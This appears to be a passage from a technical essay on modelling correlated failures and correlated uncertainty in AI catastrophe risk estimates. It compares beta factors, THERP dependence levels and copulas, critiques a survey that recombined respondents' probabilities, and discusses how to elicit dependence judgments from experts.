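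Fleming and Raabe estimated β for six types of component and found values clustered between 0.1 and 0.2. They suggested that β might be a more fundamental measure than the rate of common failures. If so, a modeler with no data on joint failures could use a β estimated elsewhere. Samanta and Mitra report an objection from Edwards and Watson, who saw little justification for the ratio because nobody had shown that shared and separate failures are similar in nature. If engineers improve a pump so that p falls from 0.01 to 0.001 and β stays fixed at 0.1, the calculated probability of a double failure falls by a factor of more than ten, even if the improvement did nothing about the shared cause.

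Borrowing a value for β is even riskier for AI. With β between 0.1 and 0.2, the calculated probability of both L and M is 5% to 7%, about half the correct figure of 13%. β would have to be about 0.62 to give 13%.

The method is still a quick way to test an assumption of independence. Murray and colleagues note that people who put probabilities on safety cases, which are structured arguments that an AI system is safe enough to deploy, often assume the separate arguments are independent. Suppose a developer has two arguments, either of which would be enough, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong. If they are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%. This rises to 0.7% with β = 0.1 and to about 1.2% with β = 0.2.

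### The Reactor Safety Study's midpoint

The 1975 Reactor Safety Study handled dependent failures without any data on how often they occurred. The analysts began with a range for the probability that two failures would both occur, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains in the study's appendices, which include *Failure Data, Appendix III to Reactor Safety Study* (1975). The top of the range was Fréchet's upper limit, which is the smaller of the two separate probabilities. The bottom was normally their product, as under independence. If even the highest value was too small to matter to the system as a whole, the analysts could stop there.

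If it did matter and they could learn nothing more, they kept the whole range and put its median at the geometric midpoint:

P(both) ≈ √[P(A)P(B) × min(P(A), P(B))]

In one example, each of two sets of amplifiers has a one-in-1,000 chance of having been miscalibrated by a technician. The probability that both are miscalibrated lies between one in a million and one in 1,000, and the geometric mean of those bounds is about three in 100,000.

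For two events with the same probability p, the formula reduces to p^1.5, so the probability of the second event given the first is √p. That is 0.45 if p is 0.2, 0.1 if p is 0.01, and 0.01 if p is 0.0001. The dependence therefore weakens as the events get rarer, and there is no general reason why it should. Samanta and Mitra make a similar criticism. They point out that a very low value at the lower end of the range pulls the estimate down, so the method increasingly underestimates joint failures as the separate failures become less likely. For L and M, the method gives 8.9%, which is better than the 4% under independence but still well below 13%.

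A later review by Lewis and colleagues called the geometric midpoint arbitrary but said most models would not produce wildly different results. Samanta and Mitra tested other choices by treating the two ends of the range as the 5th and 95th percentiles of several standard distributions. A normal distribution puts the median at the arithmetic midpoint, which for the amplifiers is about five in 10,000, roughly 16 times the study's estimate.

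The study found that common failures generally made little difference to its accident probabilities, because it needed only order-of-magnitude accuracy and many of its systems could already fail from a single broken component or human error. This finding is little reassurance when modeling a stack of AI safeguards in which no single failure is enough to cause harm, because all of the risk then comes from joint failures.

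### Levels of dependence for human error

Psychologists working on reactor safety faced the same problem with human error. An operator who forgets to reopen one valve will probably forget the one next to it. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) replaced the geometric midpoint with a method that gives somewhat higher estimates. The method is part of the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), and its formulas are still in use.

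The analyst picks one of five levels of dependence. Each level moves the probability of the second error a fixed fraction, a, of the way from its ordinary value p up to 1:

P(second error | first error) = a + (1 − a)p

| Level | a | Formula | M given L, with p = 0.2 | Both | At least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero | 0 | p | 0.20 | 4% | 36% |
| Low | 1/20 | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.24 | 4.8% | 35.2% |
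| Moderate | 1/7 | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.31 | 6.3% | 33.7% |
| High | 1/2 | (1 + p)/2 | 0.60 | 12% | 28% |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 20% | 20% |

An analyst who judged the dependence between L and M to be "high" would get 0.6, close to the correct 0.65. Getting exactly 0.65 requires a = 0.5625, which is also the correlation coefficient between L and M. When two events are equally likely, a always equals their correlation coefficient, so choosing a level of dependence means choosing a correlation of 0, 0.05, 0.14, 0.5 or 1.

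The handbook has matching formulas for what happens after a success. At the "high" level, they give M a probability of 0.1 if L does not occur, so the marginal probability of M is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, as it should be.

This consistency disappears when the two probabilities differ. Swain and Guttmann give an example with high dependence between one task with an error probability of 0.01 and another with 0.001. If the operator does the riskier task first, the probability of both errors is 0.01 × 0.5005, or about 0.005. In the opposite order it is about 0.0005. If 0.001 is a marginal probability, the larger answer exceeds Fréchet's upper limit. The contradiction does not arise in the handbook because its basic probabilities describe each task without any influence from the others. Risk modelers who start from marginal probabilities should apply the formula to the rarer event first, and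 then choose the probability on the remaining branch so that the other event keeps its marginal probability.

The handbook recommends choosing a level by looking at how close two tasks are in time, place and function, and how similar the people doing them are. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should take the higher. One of its examples is a person checking their own tax return. Dependence is high if they immediately repeat the same sums in the same order, because they are likely to repeat any mistake. It is lower if they add the columns in the opposite direction. If they wait a day, the arithmetic is practically independent, but they will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way again. An analyst could ask similar questions about two safety tests of an AI model, such as whether the same team designed both.

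The values assigned to the middle levels are the weak point. Swain and Guttmann first tried about 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but found the jump from "zero" to "low" too large. For two tasks that each fail 1% of the time, it raised the joint probability from one in 10,000 to about 25 in 10,000. They called the values they settled on "interim". Yang and Park (2026) write in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that these values had no documented technical basis, but that analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades.

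Yang and Park tried to measure a instead, using student operators on a reactor simulator. If w students fail one action and m of those also fail a later one, then m/w estimates the conditional probability, and rearranging the formula gives:

a = (m/w − p)/(1 − p)

For the eight pairs of actions Yang and Park list, a ranges from 20% to 100%, so even the lowest estimate is above the handbook's "moderate". But in each pair only one or two students failed both actions, and one of the two estimates of 100% is based on a single student. Yang and Park also had to assume p, because every action in the experiment was influenced by earlier ones. They used 0.001, a value from another method, although students failed the first action of these pairs between 6% and 33% of the time. The estimate of 20% comes from five students who failed one action, one of whom also failed the next. If students fail that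 second action 20% of the time anyway, the correct value of a is zero. The experiment is too small to replace the handbook's numbers, but it shows a method for doing so.

In a newer method from the NRC, the analyst works out how the first error would change the circumstances of the next task, for example by leaving less time for it. The analyst then recalculates the probability of the second error instead of using fixed levels. This takes more work and requires the analyst to identify how one error leads to another.

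### Copulas

The beta factor and the THERP levels apply to events that either happen or don't. A copula can also join quantities, such as the amount of damage from each kind of incident. It is a function that combines separate probability distributions into one joint distribution with a chosen dependence. Its basis is a theorem that the mathematician Abe Sklar published in 1959:

P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(P(X ≤ x), P(Y ≤ y))

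Sklar proved that for any joint distribution there is a function C, the copula, that makes this equation true. An analyst can therefore estimate the distributions of X and Y separately, and then choose C to represent the dependence between them. If C(u, v) = uv, the two quantities are independent. If C(u, v) is the smaller of u and v, they have the strongest possible positive dependence.

The most common choice is the Gaussian copula. For two yes-or-no events it works as follows:

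1. Give each event a hidden score drawn from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Set a threshold for each score so that the score falls below it with the event's marginal probability. For a probability of 0.2, the threshold is −0.84.
3. Give the two scores a correlation, ρ.
4. Calculate the probability that both scores fall below their thresholds, which is the probability of both events.

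Step 4 usually requires software, but there is a simple formula for two events with even odds:

P(both) = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π

When two events each have a 50% chance, both thresholds are zero, so both events occur when both scores are negative. These outcomes fill a quarter of the plane, which is also their probability if the scores are independent. If the scores have correlation ρ, rescaling the axes to remove it turns that quarter into a wedge with an angle of π/2 + arcsin(ρ). The probability that both events occur is the wedge's share of the full circle. At ρ = 0.5, this is one third.

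For L and M, a ρ of about 0.8 reproduces the joint probability of 13%. This is larger than the correlation of 0.56 between the incidents themselves, because ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores. The two are easy to confuse, and an analyst who enters 0.56 for ρ gets a joint probability of only 9.4%.

### Fitting the pair does not fix the extremes

The probabilities of L and M place only one constraint on the copula, C(0.2, 0.2) = 0.13, and infinitely many copulas satisfy it. Sklar's theorem guarantees a unique copula only for continuous quantities, and L and M are yes-or-no events. For this pair alone, specifying a copula is an indirect way of entering a joint probability of 13%. The choice of copula matters once the analyst also uses it for something else, such as more severe incidents.

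Suppose the hidden scores measure how badly things go, with lower scores being worse. A score in the lowest 20% means a serious incident, as before, and a score in the lowest 1% means a catastrophic one. The Clayton copula ties the worst outcomes together especially strongly:

C(u, v) = (u^(−θ) + v^(−θ) − 1)^(−1/θ)

With θ = 1.5, it gives a 13% probability of two serious incidents. It can also be reversed, so that the mildest outcomes are the most strongly correlated, and refitted to give 13% again.

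| Copula | Both incidents serious | Both catastrophic | Second catastrophic, given the first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clayton | 13% | 0.63% | 63% |
| Gaussian | 13% | 0.38% | 38% |
| Clayton, turned around | 13% | 0.07% | 7% |
| Independent | 4% | 0.01% | 1% |

The first three rows have the same probabilities for serious incidents, and so the same correlations between them, but their probabilities of a double catastrophe differ by a factor of nine. Statisticians describe this difference using tail dependence, the limit that the probability in the last column approaches as the threshold for "catastrophic" becomes more extreme. That probability stays at 63% with the Clayton copula, but with the Gaussian copula it falls to 27% for one-in-1,000 events and eventually to zero, for any ρ below 1. A modeler who picks the Gaussian copula because it is familiar therefore also assumes that the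 very worst outcomes are nearly unrelated.

The analyst could not use records of ordinary serious incidents to choose between the three copulas, because all three fit those records equally well. The choice would require data on catastrophes or an argument about how they arise. If a catastrophic loss of control would probably involve an AI so capable that criminals could also do enormous damage with it, the Clayton copula is the better choice.

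The methods also give different results for more than two events. The table below uses the earlier example of four kinds of incident linked only by the race. Each method has the correct probability for each incident (20%) and for two together (13%). For THERP, this requires setting a to 0.5625 instead of using one of the five levels. THERP conditions each event only on the one just before it.

| Method | Exactly three incidents | All four | At least one |
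| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Race as common cause (correct) | 8.2% | 8.2% | 35% |
| Gaussian copula, ρ ≈ 0.8 | 6.3% | 8.6% | 34% |
| THERP formula, a = 0.5625 | 6.7% | 5.5% | 39% |
| Beta factor, β ≈ 0.62 | 0.2% | 12.3% | 39% |
| Independent | 2.6% | 0.16% | 59% |

Any of these corrections is far better than assuming independence. The beta factor model overstates the chance of all four incidents by half and gives almost no chance of exactly three, because its shared cause always produces all four. Samanta and Mitra point out a related problem in how engineers estimate β. For a system that needs two of its three units to work, engineers count a failure of two units and a failure of all three as the same kind of event.

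THERP understates the chance of all four incidents because it bases each one's probability only on the incident just before it. After three incidents in a row, it still gives the fourth a probability of 0.65 instead of about 0.8. The Gaussian copula does best here because giving every pair of scores the same positive correlation is equivalent to giving all the scores one hidden common factor, and the race resembles such a factor.

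### Copulas in models of AI risk

In 2025, Perrier, who also worked on the paper by Touzet and colleagues, proposed modelling AI risk by combining copulas with Markov chains. A Markov chain moves between states over time, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. The states of one pathway might be "under control", "strained" and "serious incident". Each pathway has its own chain to represent timing, and a copula can make the chains tend to move together.

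In an invented example, two pathways start under control, two states away from a serious incident, and each has a 50% chance of getting one state worse in each of two years. If their moves are independent, both end in a serious incident with probability 1/16, or about 6%. If a Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.5 joins the moves within each year, both get worse in a given year with probability 1/3, and both end in a serious incident with probability 1/9, or about 11%. The effect of a moderate correlation within each year compounds over time. However, the modeler has to estimate a probability for every move as well as a copula, and there is hardly any AI incident data from which to estimate either.

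Touzet and colleagues include copulas in their review of methods that could be adapted to advanced AI, but say that better ways to handle dependence and extreme outcomes still need to be developed. Murray and colleagues, at SaferAI, used common parents instead, which suits their aim of updating a risk estimate whenever a new AI model gets a higher benchmark score. They can update a shared variable for AI capability directly from the new score, whereas nobody knows how much a higher score should change ρ.

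For policy questions, the beta factor, the THERP levels and copulas have the same limitation as the short tree. They reproduce the correlation between L and M without showing how preventing L would affect M. A β of 0.62, an a of 0.5625 and a ρ of 0.8 are equally compatible with a hidden common cause and with loss of control itself leading to misuse.

An analyst also cannot assume that the correlation will stay the same after a policy change. Halving the chance of a race lowers the marginal probabilities of L and M to 0.125 and the correlation between them from 0.56 to 0.46. An analyst who updated the marginals but kept the old correlation would put the probability of both incidents at 7.7% instead of 6.6%.

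## When uncertainties about the probabilities are correlated

A tree can have the right branches and still give the wrong total if the probabilities on them are uncertain and their errors are correlated. This problem is easy to miss in a simple simulation, which replaces each probability with a range and samples from each range independently.

In the race tree, the path from a race to a loss-of-control incident has probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Suppose the analyst is unsure how reckless AI developers are. If they are reckless, a race has probability 0.3, and loss of control during a race has probability 0.9. If they are careful, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.7. The analyst thinks the two cases are equally likely, so the probability of a race still averages 0.2, and the probability of loss of control during a race still averages 0.8. But the path has probability 0.27 if developers are reckless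 and 0.07 if they are careful, which averages 0.17 rather than 0.16.

The extra 0.01 is the covariance of the two numbers:

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

E[X] is the average of X over everything the analyst thinks possible. The covariance is the average of (X − E[X]) × (Y − E[Y]), which is positive if X and Y tend to be above or below their averages together. In this example, X and Y are either both 0.1 above their averages or both 0.1 below them, so the covariance is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

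A simulation that draws the two numbers independently will pair 0.3 with 0.7 as often as with 0.9. The four possible products are 0.07, 0.09, 0.21 and 0.27, which average 0.16. Running the simulation for longer does not correct for the missing correlation. If only one number on the path were uncertain, the covariance would be zero and the analyst would need only that number's average.

An analyst who enters a single number on each branch can get the right answer by conditioning each number on the earlier branches. A race is evidence that developers are reckless, and raises the probability that they are from 50% to 75%. The probability of loss of control after a race is therefore 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.85, and the probability of a race followed by loss of control is 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.17. A simulation that samples correlated numbers separately fails to update on earlier steps, which is the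 first error in the multiple-stage fallacy.

The effect grows quickly with the length of the path. Suppose each step's probability is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.8, so that it averages 0.6.

| Number of steps | Mean if each number is drawn separately | Mean if all are high or all are low | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 36% | 40% | 1.1 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 28.8% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 4.7% | 13.3% | 2.9 |
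| 10 | 0.6% | 5.4% | 8.9 |

With six steps, nearly all of the 13.3% comes from the half of cases in which every number is high. If the numbers are drawn separately, all six are high in only one case in 64 on average. Even if one shared factor gave every pair of steps a correlation of just 0.2, the six-step mean would rise from 4.7% to 6.3%.

### A survey that recombined its respondents

In the 2022 essay *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, posted under the name Froolow, the health economist Bates argued that people who multiply uncertain probabilities overestimate the risk from AI. He wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund that put the risk of catastrophe from AGI at 15%. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

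He surveyed 42 readers of websites where people discuss AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. His questions followed Carlsmith's chain, except that he assumed AGI would be invented and added a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately tells an AGI to cause.

| Step, given all the earlier ones | Average answer |
| --- | --- |
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% |
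| Aligned systems are at first much harder to build than attractive misaligned ones | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| The AGI meets inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| It goes on to disempower nearly all of humanity permanently | 57.0% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product | 18.7% |

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. For each one, he picked one person's answer to the first question at random, another person's answer to the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had used this method in 2018 to study why humanity has seen no sign of alien civilizations. Just over half of the resulting probabilities were below 3%, and about 5% were at least 50%. Their arithmetic mean was 9.6%, but Bates gave most prominence to the geometric mean of the odds, which was 1.6%.

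Bates's explanation is that high and low draws do not cancel out. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% already bring the total down to about 1%, and a sixth step at 100% can't raise it. This is why so many of the simulated totals are low. It does not lower the arithmetic mean, because the few chains without a low draw have totals high enough to offset the others. When a commenter asked him to multiply the arithmetic means of the six columns, Bates got 9.74%, almost exactly the mean from his 5,000 simulations. The two results match because each step was drawn separately, which makes the covariance zero.

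Another commenter suggested testing for independence by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the results with those from recombining answers across respondents. Keeping each respondent's answers together raised the arithmetic mean from 9.6% to 17.3%, and the geometric mean of the odds from 1.6% to 2.3%. People who gave a high answer at one step evidently tended to give high answers at others, and recombining the answers removed this correlation.

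### Aida and Bjorn

The most useful objection to the essay uses an invented example in which Aida gives each of six steps a probability of 10% and Bjorn gives each 99%. Multiplying the six probabilities gives one in a million for Aida and 94% for Bjorn. Someone who gives each of them a 50% chance of being right should average the two totals and put the risk at 47%.

The commenter contrasted this with 0.4%, intended as the result of the essay's method, but that figure comes from a different operation. Mixing the steps independently gives each one an average probability of 0.545, and 0.545⁶ is about 2.6%. The 0.4% comes from taking the geometric mean of the odds for Aida's and Bjorn's totals. This means converting each total probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), multiplying the two odds, taking the square root and converting the result back to a probability.

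There are therefore two separate choices, whether to keep each person's answers together and how to average the totals:

| | Aida and Bjorn, answers together | Aida and Bjorn, answers mixed | Survey, answers together | Survey, answers mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 47% | 2.6% | 17.3% | 9.6% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 0.1% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

In the survey, the choice of average matters far more than whether answers from different respondents are mixed. Mixing the answers cuts the arithmetic mean by a little under half. Switching to the geometric mean cuts the result by a factor of six or seven, whether or not the answers are mixed. Most of the essay's striking result therefore comes from Bates's use of the geometric mean instead of the arithmetic mean, and would remain if each respondent's answers were kept together.

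The geometric mean of the odds also changes little when the factors are correlated. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, however the factors depend on each other. A geometric mean of probabilities would therefore be exactly the same with and without mixing. Small odds are close to the corresponding probabilities, so the geometric mean of the odds changes mainly because of the few totals that are large. An analyst who wants to know whether dependence matters should compare arithmetic means.

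### Which average is the risk?

Once an analyst has settled on a distribution for a probability, the arithmetic mean is the right average to use in making a decision. One commenter illustrated this with two coins. The first is fair, and the second lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think each equally likely. You win if both land heads, so your chance is either 1% or 49%, which averages 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the bet is worth taking at any chance above 20%, so someone who relied on the geometric mean would turn down a good bet.

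The essay's simulation contains a similar contradiction. It gives a 7.6% chance that the risk exceeds 35%. Those cases alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35 = 2.7% to the overall probability of catastrophe, which is more than 1.6%.

Bates defended 0.4% as a better summary of Aida's and Bjorn's estimates, because averaging their totals in effect rounds Aida's one in a million to about 1%. Averaging does have this effect, but it is harmless here because, if Aida has a 50% chance of being right, the difference between one in a million and one in a hundred changes the overall risk by only half a percentage point.

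The method made more sense for alien civilizations because the question there was how likely their number was to be zero, which depends on the spread of possible numbers. Bates borrows an illustration from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which a coin toss decides whether the universe contains ten billion alien civilizations or none. The expected number is five billion, but there is a 50% chance of seeing none, so an empty sky is no surprise. If a coin toss instead decided whether the risk from AI was 3% or 33%, the probability of catastrophe would be the average, 18%.

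The case for the geometric mean of odds is stronger when several forecasters have considered the same question and the aim is to pool their judgments. Its defenders in the discussion cited two large comparisons in which it had beaten the arithmetic mean and the median. They also recommended the arithmetic mean for models that contradict each other, as Aida's and Bjorn's seem to. Even for pooling, the result can depend on a few extreme answers. When Bates followed a commenter's suggestion and removed the top and bottom 10% of answers to each question, his headline figure rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

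### The defence of independence

Bates agreed that correlation was the essay's biggest limitation, but thought the steps were independent enough for its conclusion to hold. He knew of no work that made a strong theoretical case for correlation between particular steps, though Soares's argument about Carlsmith's chain is one.

Bates also calculated the correlation between every pair of questions. More were statistically significant than chance would produce, mostly those involving the question about alignment, and positive correlations outnumbered negative ones, which he found reassuring. But with 42 respondents, a correlation has to reach about 0.3 to count as significant. Six questions form 15 pairs, and many correlations too small to pass the test can still add up to a large effect on the product.

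The lowest answers show the pattern more clearly. According to Bates, five people gave exactly one answer below 10%, two gave two, two gave three, and one gave four, which makes 19 low answers from ten people. If those 19 had been scattered at random among the respondents, we would expect about 0.3 people to have three or more, but three people did. Recombining the answers spreads the low ones out, so at least 37% of the recombined chains would contain an answer below 10%, although only 24% of respondents gave one.

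As another check, he merged some of the steps, leaving four. The geometric mean hardly changed, which he took as evidence that correlation between a few steps would not alter the conclusion. But the geometric mean is nearly insensitive to correlation, so its stability is only weak evidence for that claim.

His point about missing data was stronger. When a respondent skipped a question, the simulation can draw someone else's answer, but calculating that respondent's own product requires all six answers. The two methods would therefore differ somewhat even if the answers were independent. If the spreadsheet left blanks out of the multiplication, it treated those steps as certain, which made the 17.3% too high. Bates estimated that correlation might be cutting his result by about half, and said an error of that size would not undermine an argument about orders of magnitude. Half is about right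 for the effect on the arithmetic mean.

Even when each respondent's answers are kept together, their step-by-step answers imply a much lower probability of catastrophe than their direct answers. Asked directly, respondents gave an average of 23.2%, using the geometric mean of odds. Multiplying each respondent's six step-by-step answers and averaging the products the same way gives 2.3%, so the direct answers imply odds about 13 times as high. Bates considered the 23.2% consistent with the 18.7% in the table, but the 18.7% is a product of group averages. Respondents may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind, or they may not have conditioned far enough at each step. In either case, the six answers do not fully represent what they believed.

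### Disagreement about the world, or temperament?

Whether to keep each person's answers together depends on why they are correlated. Aida and Bjorn might disagree about a fact that affects all six steps, such as how hard alignment is. Then one of them is roughly right throughout, and it is unlikely that Aida is right about three steps and Bjorn about the other three. Mixing their answers produces 64 combinations, 62 of which include answers from both and so describe worlds that neither believes in.

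Alternatively, Aida might be cheerful and Bjorn gloomy. Their answers would then be correlated even if nothing in the world linked the steps. Suppose each of six steps has a true probability of 0.6, but half of the respondents say 0.4 for every step and the other half say 0.8. The true probability of all six steps is 0.6⁶ = 4.7%. Averaging the respondents' overall probabilities gives 13.3%, almost three times the true value, while averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying gives the correct 4.7%.

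This works only if optimistic and pessimistic errors cancel out. If all the respondents err in the same direction, neither method removes the bias, and comparing their answers won't reveal it. Bates recruited from communities where many people worry about AI, so a shared bias is a real possibility.

The two explanations lead to very different forecasts if the first step comes true. If Aida and Bjorn disagree about the world, the first step is strong evidence for Bjorn, whose probability of being right rises from 50% to 91%. The second step then has a probability of about 0.91, and the risk of catastrophe rises from 47% to 86%. If they differ only in temperament, the second step still has a probability of 0.545, and the risk rises from 2.6% to 4.8%. A government that planned to tighten its rules as the early steps came true would need to know which explanation was closer to the truth.

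The survey offers a little evidence that the correlations reflect disagreement about how hard alignment is rather than general optimism. Optimism should affect every answer, but the correlations were concentrated around alignment. On the question about deliberate misuse, an optimist would give a high probability that nobody tells an AGI to cause a catastrophe, which raises the total risk of an accidental one. Optimism should therefore produce negative correlations between that answer and most of the others. But significance tests on 15 pairs of answers from 42 people cannot settle which explanation is right.

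A better test would be to ask each respondent what probabilities they would give the later steps if an earlier one turned out differently than they expected. Analysts could also check resolved questions to see whether people who were wrong about one step were usually wrong about others. Until such evidence is available, an analyst can weight each explanation. Equal weights give Aida and Bjorn a combined risk of about 25%.

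### Drawing a whole worldview at a time

The simplest remedy is to sample experts rather than individual estimates. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI do this in the simulations behind their models of cyberattacks. Each expert gives a best guess and a plausible range for every quantity, and the software turns these into probability distributions. On each run, it picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every quantity from that expert's distributions. Over many runs the results represent all the experts, but no single run combines one expert's view of attackers with another's view of defenses. For Aida and Bjorn, this procedure gives 47%.

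It preserves correlations between experts but not necessarily those within one expert's own uncertainty. The analyst who was unsure whether developers are reckless is a single expert with two correlated numbers. Drawing each number from its own range would still give 0.16 instead of 0.17, unless the model also contained a variable for recklessness. Murray and colleagues draw causes before their effects, but they do not add correlations between quantities that the network does not connect.

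Sampling by expert also treats temperament as if it were knowledge about the world, and it can't detect errors that all the experts share. Shared errors are a particular concern when a language model simulates the experts. Murray and colleagues gave one model five detailed professional profiles to make its answers vary. If the model overestimates how much AI helps attackers, all five simulated experts may do the same, and the spread between their estimates will not show the error.

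A second remedy is to draw a shared worldview first and then the numbers that depend on it. This works even for a single analyst. In the example about recklessness, each run would first decide whether developers are reckless and then use either 0.3 and 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.7. The method also allows partial correlation. Suppose each run picks Aida's or Bjorn's worldview, but each step has a 10% chance of following the other one instead. The average risk is then 27%, between the 2.6% from independent mixing and the 47% from keeping each worldview's answers together. The 10% is a judgment, but the analyst has to state it, whereas drawing each number separately leaves the assumption of independence unstated.

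An analyst who cannot justify any particular strength of correlation can report both extremes. For a single path, making all the numbers rise and fall together gives the highest mean that their separate distributions allow. Drawing them independently gives the lowest mean if there are no negative correlations. The resulting range for Aida and Bjorn, 2.6% to 47%, is unsatisfying, but it shows that the dependence between their answers matters more than almost any single number in the chain.

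The AI Safety Camp tree offers something close to this choice. Users can enter a range for each probability and pick one of two settings. "Worst case" treats the ends of each range as the lowest and highest possible values. "Independent" treats them as the 10th and 90th percentiles and runs a simulation that draws each probability separately. Herrington and colleagues generally recommend the independent setting, but consider the worst-case setting useful for seeing everything the user thinks plausible.

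On a path of six steps, each with a range from 0.4 to 0.8, the worst-case setting gives a total between 0.4% and 26%, while the independent setting gives roughly 1.5% to 9%. If all six ranges reflect a single doubt, the independent result is much too narrow. The worst-case setting is then also less cautious than its name suggests, because 0.4% and 26% are the 10th and 90th percentiles of the total, which has a one-in-five chance of falling outside them.

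The tree can also show how much the total's range would narrow if the user became more certain about one node. If the draws are independent, this feature will understate the value of research on a question that affects several nodes. Learning whether alignment is hard might narrow all six ranges, but the tool narrows only one at a time.

### Probabilities of probabilities

In 2023, members of the MTAIR project published an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain. It gives each premise a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over what the premise's probability should be. The model converts estimates from several reviewers of Carlsmith's report to log odds and fits a bell curve to them. In one setting, it gives about a 10% chance that the total risk should be above 17%, and about a 5% chance that it should be above 27%.

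The MTAIR article describes these figures as the share of experts who would put the risk that high. The description is accurate only if the reviewers' answers are independent across premises, because the model samples the six premises separately. The article acknowledges that the covariances are probably not zero. If reviewers who were pessimistic about one premise tended to be pessimistic about the rest, the real spread of opinion would be wider, with more experts at both extremes.

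The model is more helpful on the puzzle Bates raised. Starting from Carlsmith's estimate of 5%, the MTAIR team gradually widened the uncertainty around each premise. The median risk fell to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly moved. According to the article, the direction of the effect depends on how the chain is worded. If the chain instead lists six things that must go right for survival, widening the uncertainty lowers the median chance of survival and so raises the median risk. Since the same uncertainty can move the median either way, a fall in the median is no reason to think the world is safer.

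Second-order distributions are useful when they correspond to something a person could find out. Bates gives the analogy of a house with an average annual fire risk of 10%, where the risk is 50% if a careless electrician did the wiring and 1% otherwise. An owner who cannot find out who did the wiring should act on the 10%, but should be willing to pay a good deal to find out.

For an AI risk tree, the equivalent of Smith might be the difficulty of alignment, in which case the analyst should add it to the model as a shared cause. A distribution made by mixing Aida's and Bjorn's answers is not based on any such fact. It puts 89% of its weight on risks below 1%, even though Bjorn, who has a 50% chance of being right, thinks the risk is 94%.

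## Eliciting the numbers and choosing which correlations to model

Analysts have to ask people for most of the numbers in a risk tree, using a structured procedure called elicitation. They have much more experience eliciting single probabilities than dependence, and people's answers about dependence vary with the form of the question.

Here are five ways to ask about L (loss of control) and M (misuse), with the answers that match the race tree. All five assume the person has already given L and M a probability of 0.2 each.

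| Form | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditional probability | If a loss-of-control incident happens, how likely is a misuse incident? | 65% |
| Joint probability | How likely is it that both happen? | 13% |
| Joint frequency | Out of 1,000 futures like ours, in how many do both happen? | 130 |
| Correlation | What is the correlation between them, from −1 to 1? | 0.56 |
| Verbal scale | How are they related, from 1 (very strongly negative) to 7 (very strongly positive)? | 6 |

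The analyst converts the verbal answer into a correlation by subtracting 4 and dividing by 3. An answer of 6 becomes 0.67, which is the closest value to 0.56 that the scale allows.

Another method is to ask about pairs drawn from a population, such as how likely the taller of two people is to be the heavier as well. An analyst could ask how likely the AI model that scores higher than another on one test is to score higher on a second test too, but this kind of question makes little sense for one-off events such as L and M.

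### Which questions people answer best

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) compared six elicitation methods in two experiments and found that asking directly for a correlation gave the most accurate answers. The participants were business students with some training in statistics, who judged relationships such as height and weight, or individual shares and a stock index. The verbal scale also did well. Joint probabilities were the least accurate and often implied impossible correlations. Conditional probabilities came fourth for accuracy and were among the worst for consistency. Participants found joint and conditional probabilities the hardest to judge. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews this and other work.

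Other studies had different results. Werner and colleagues cite one in which even trained statisticians struggled to judge correlations from scatterplots. In another, 14 experts answered questions about air pollution in Alabama. The three most accurate experts had given correlations directly, but conditional probabilities were more accurate on average.

The case for asking directly for a correlation is weaker for AI risk. People see heights and weights every day and can learn what a correlation of 0.5 looks like, but nobody has had such practice with AI catastrophes. Someone may also answer 0.4 to mean a moderate link, without realizing that 0.4 can be close to the maximum possible for two yes-or-no events. A conditional probability is harder to think about, but it is the number the tree uses, and the person can explain it by describing how one incident bears on the other.

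Asking for joint frequencies is a useful second question. Werner and colleagues note that frequencies make single probabilities easier to judge, though there is little evidence on whether they help as much with dependence. People often overestimate the chance that two events both happen, which is the main bias in joint judgments, and using frequencies may not remove it. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013) found that giving people more experience of the separate events did not reduce this overestimation. Someone who believes L and M are independent but puts the chance of both at 8% instead of 4% has implied that M has a 40% probability given L.

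The multiple-stage fallacy biases estimates in the opposite direction, because people who imagine that L has happened tend to raise their estimate of M too little. Asking for both the conditional and the joint probability can therefore reveal errors that either question alone would miss. If someone gives 20% for L and 40% for M given L, the implied joint probability is 8%. If they then estimate the joint probability directly at 15%, the analyst should show them the conflict and ask which answer they want to change.

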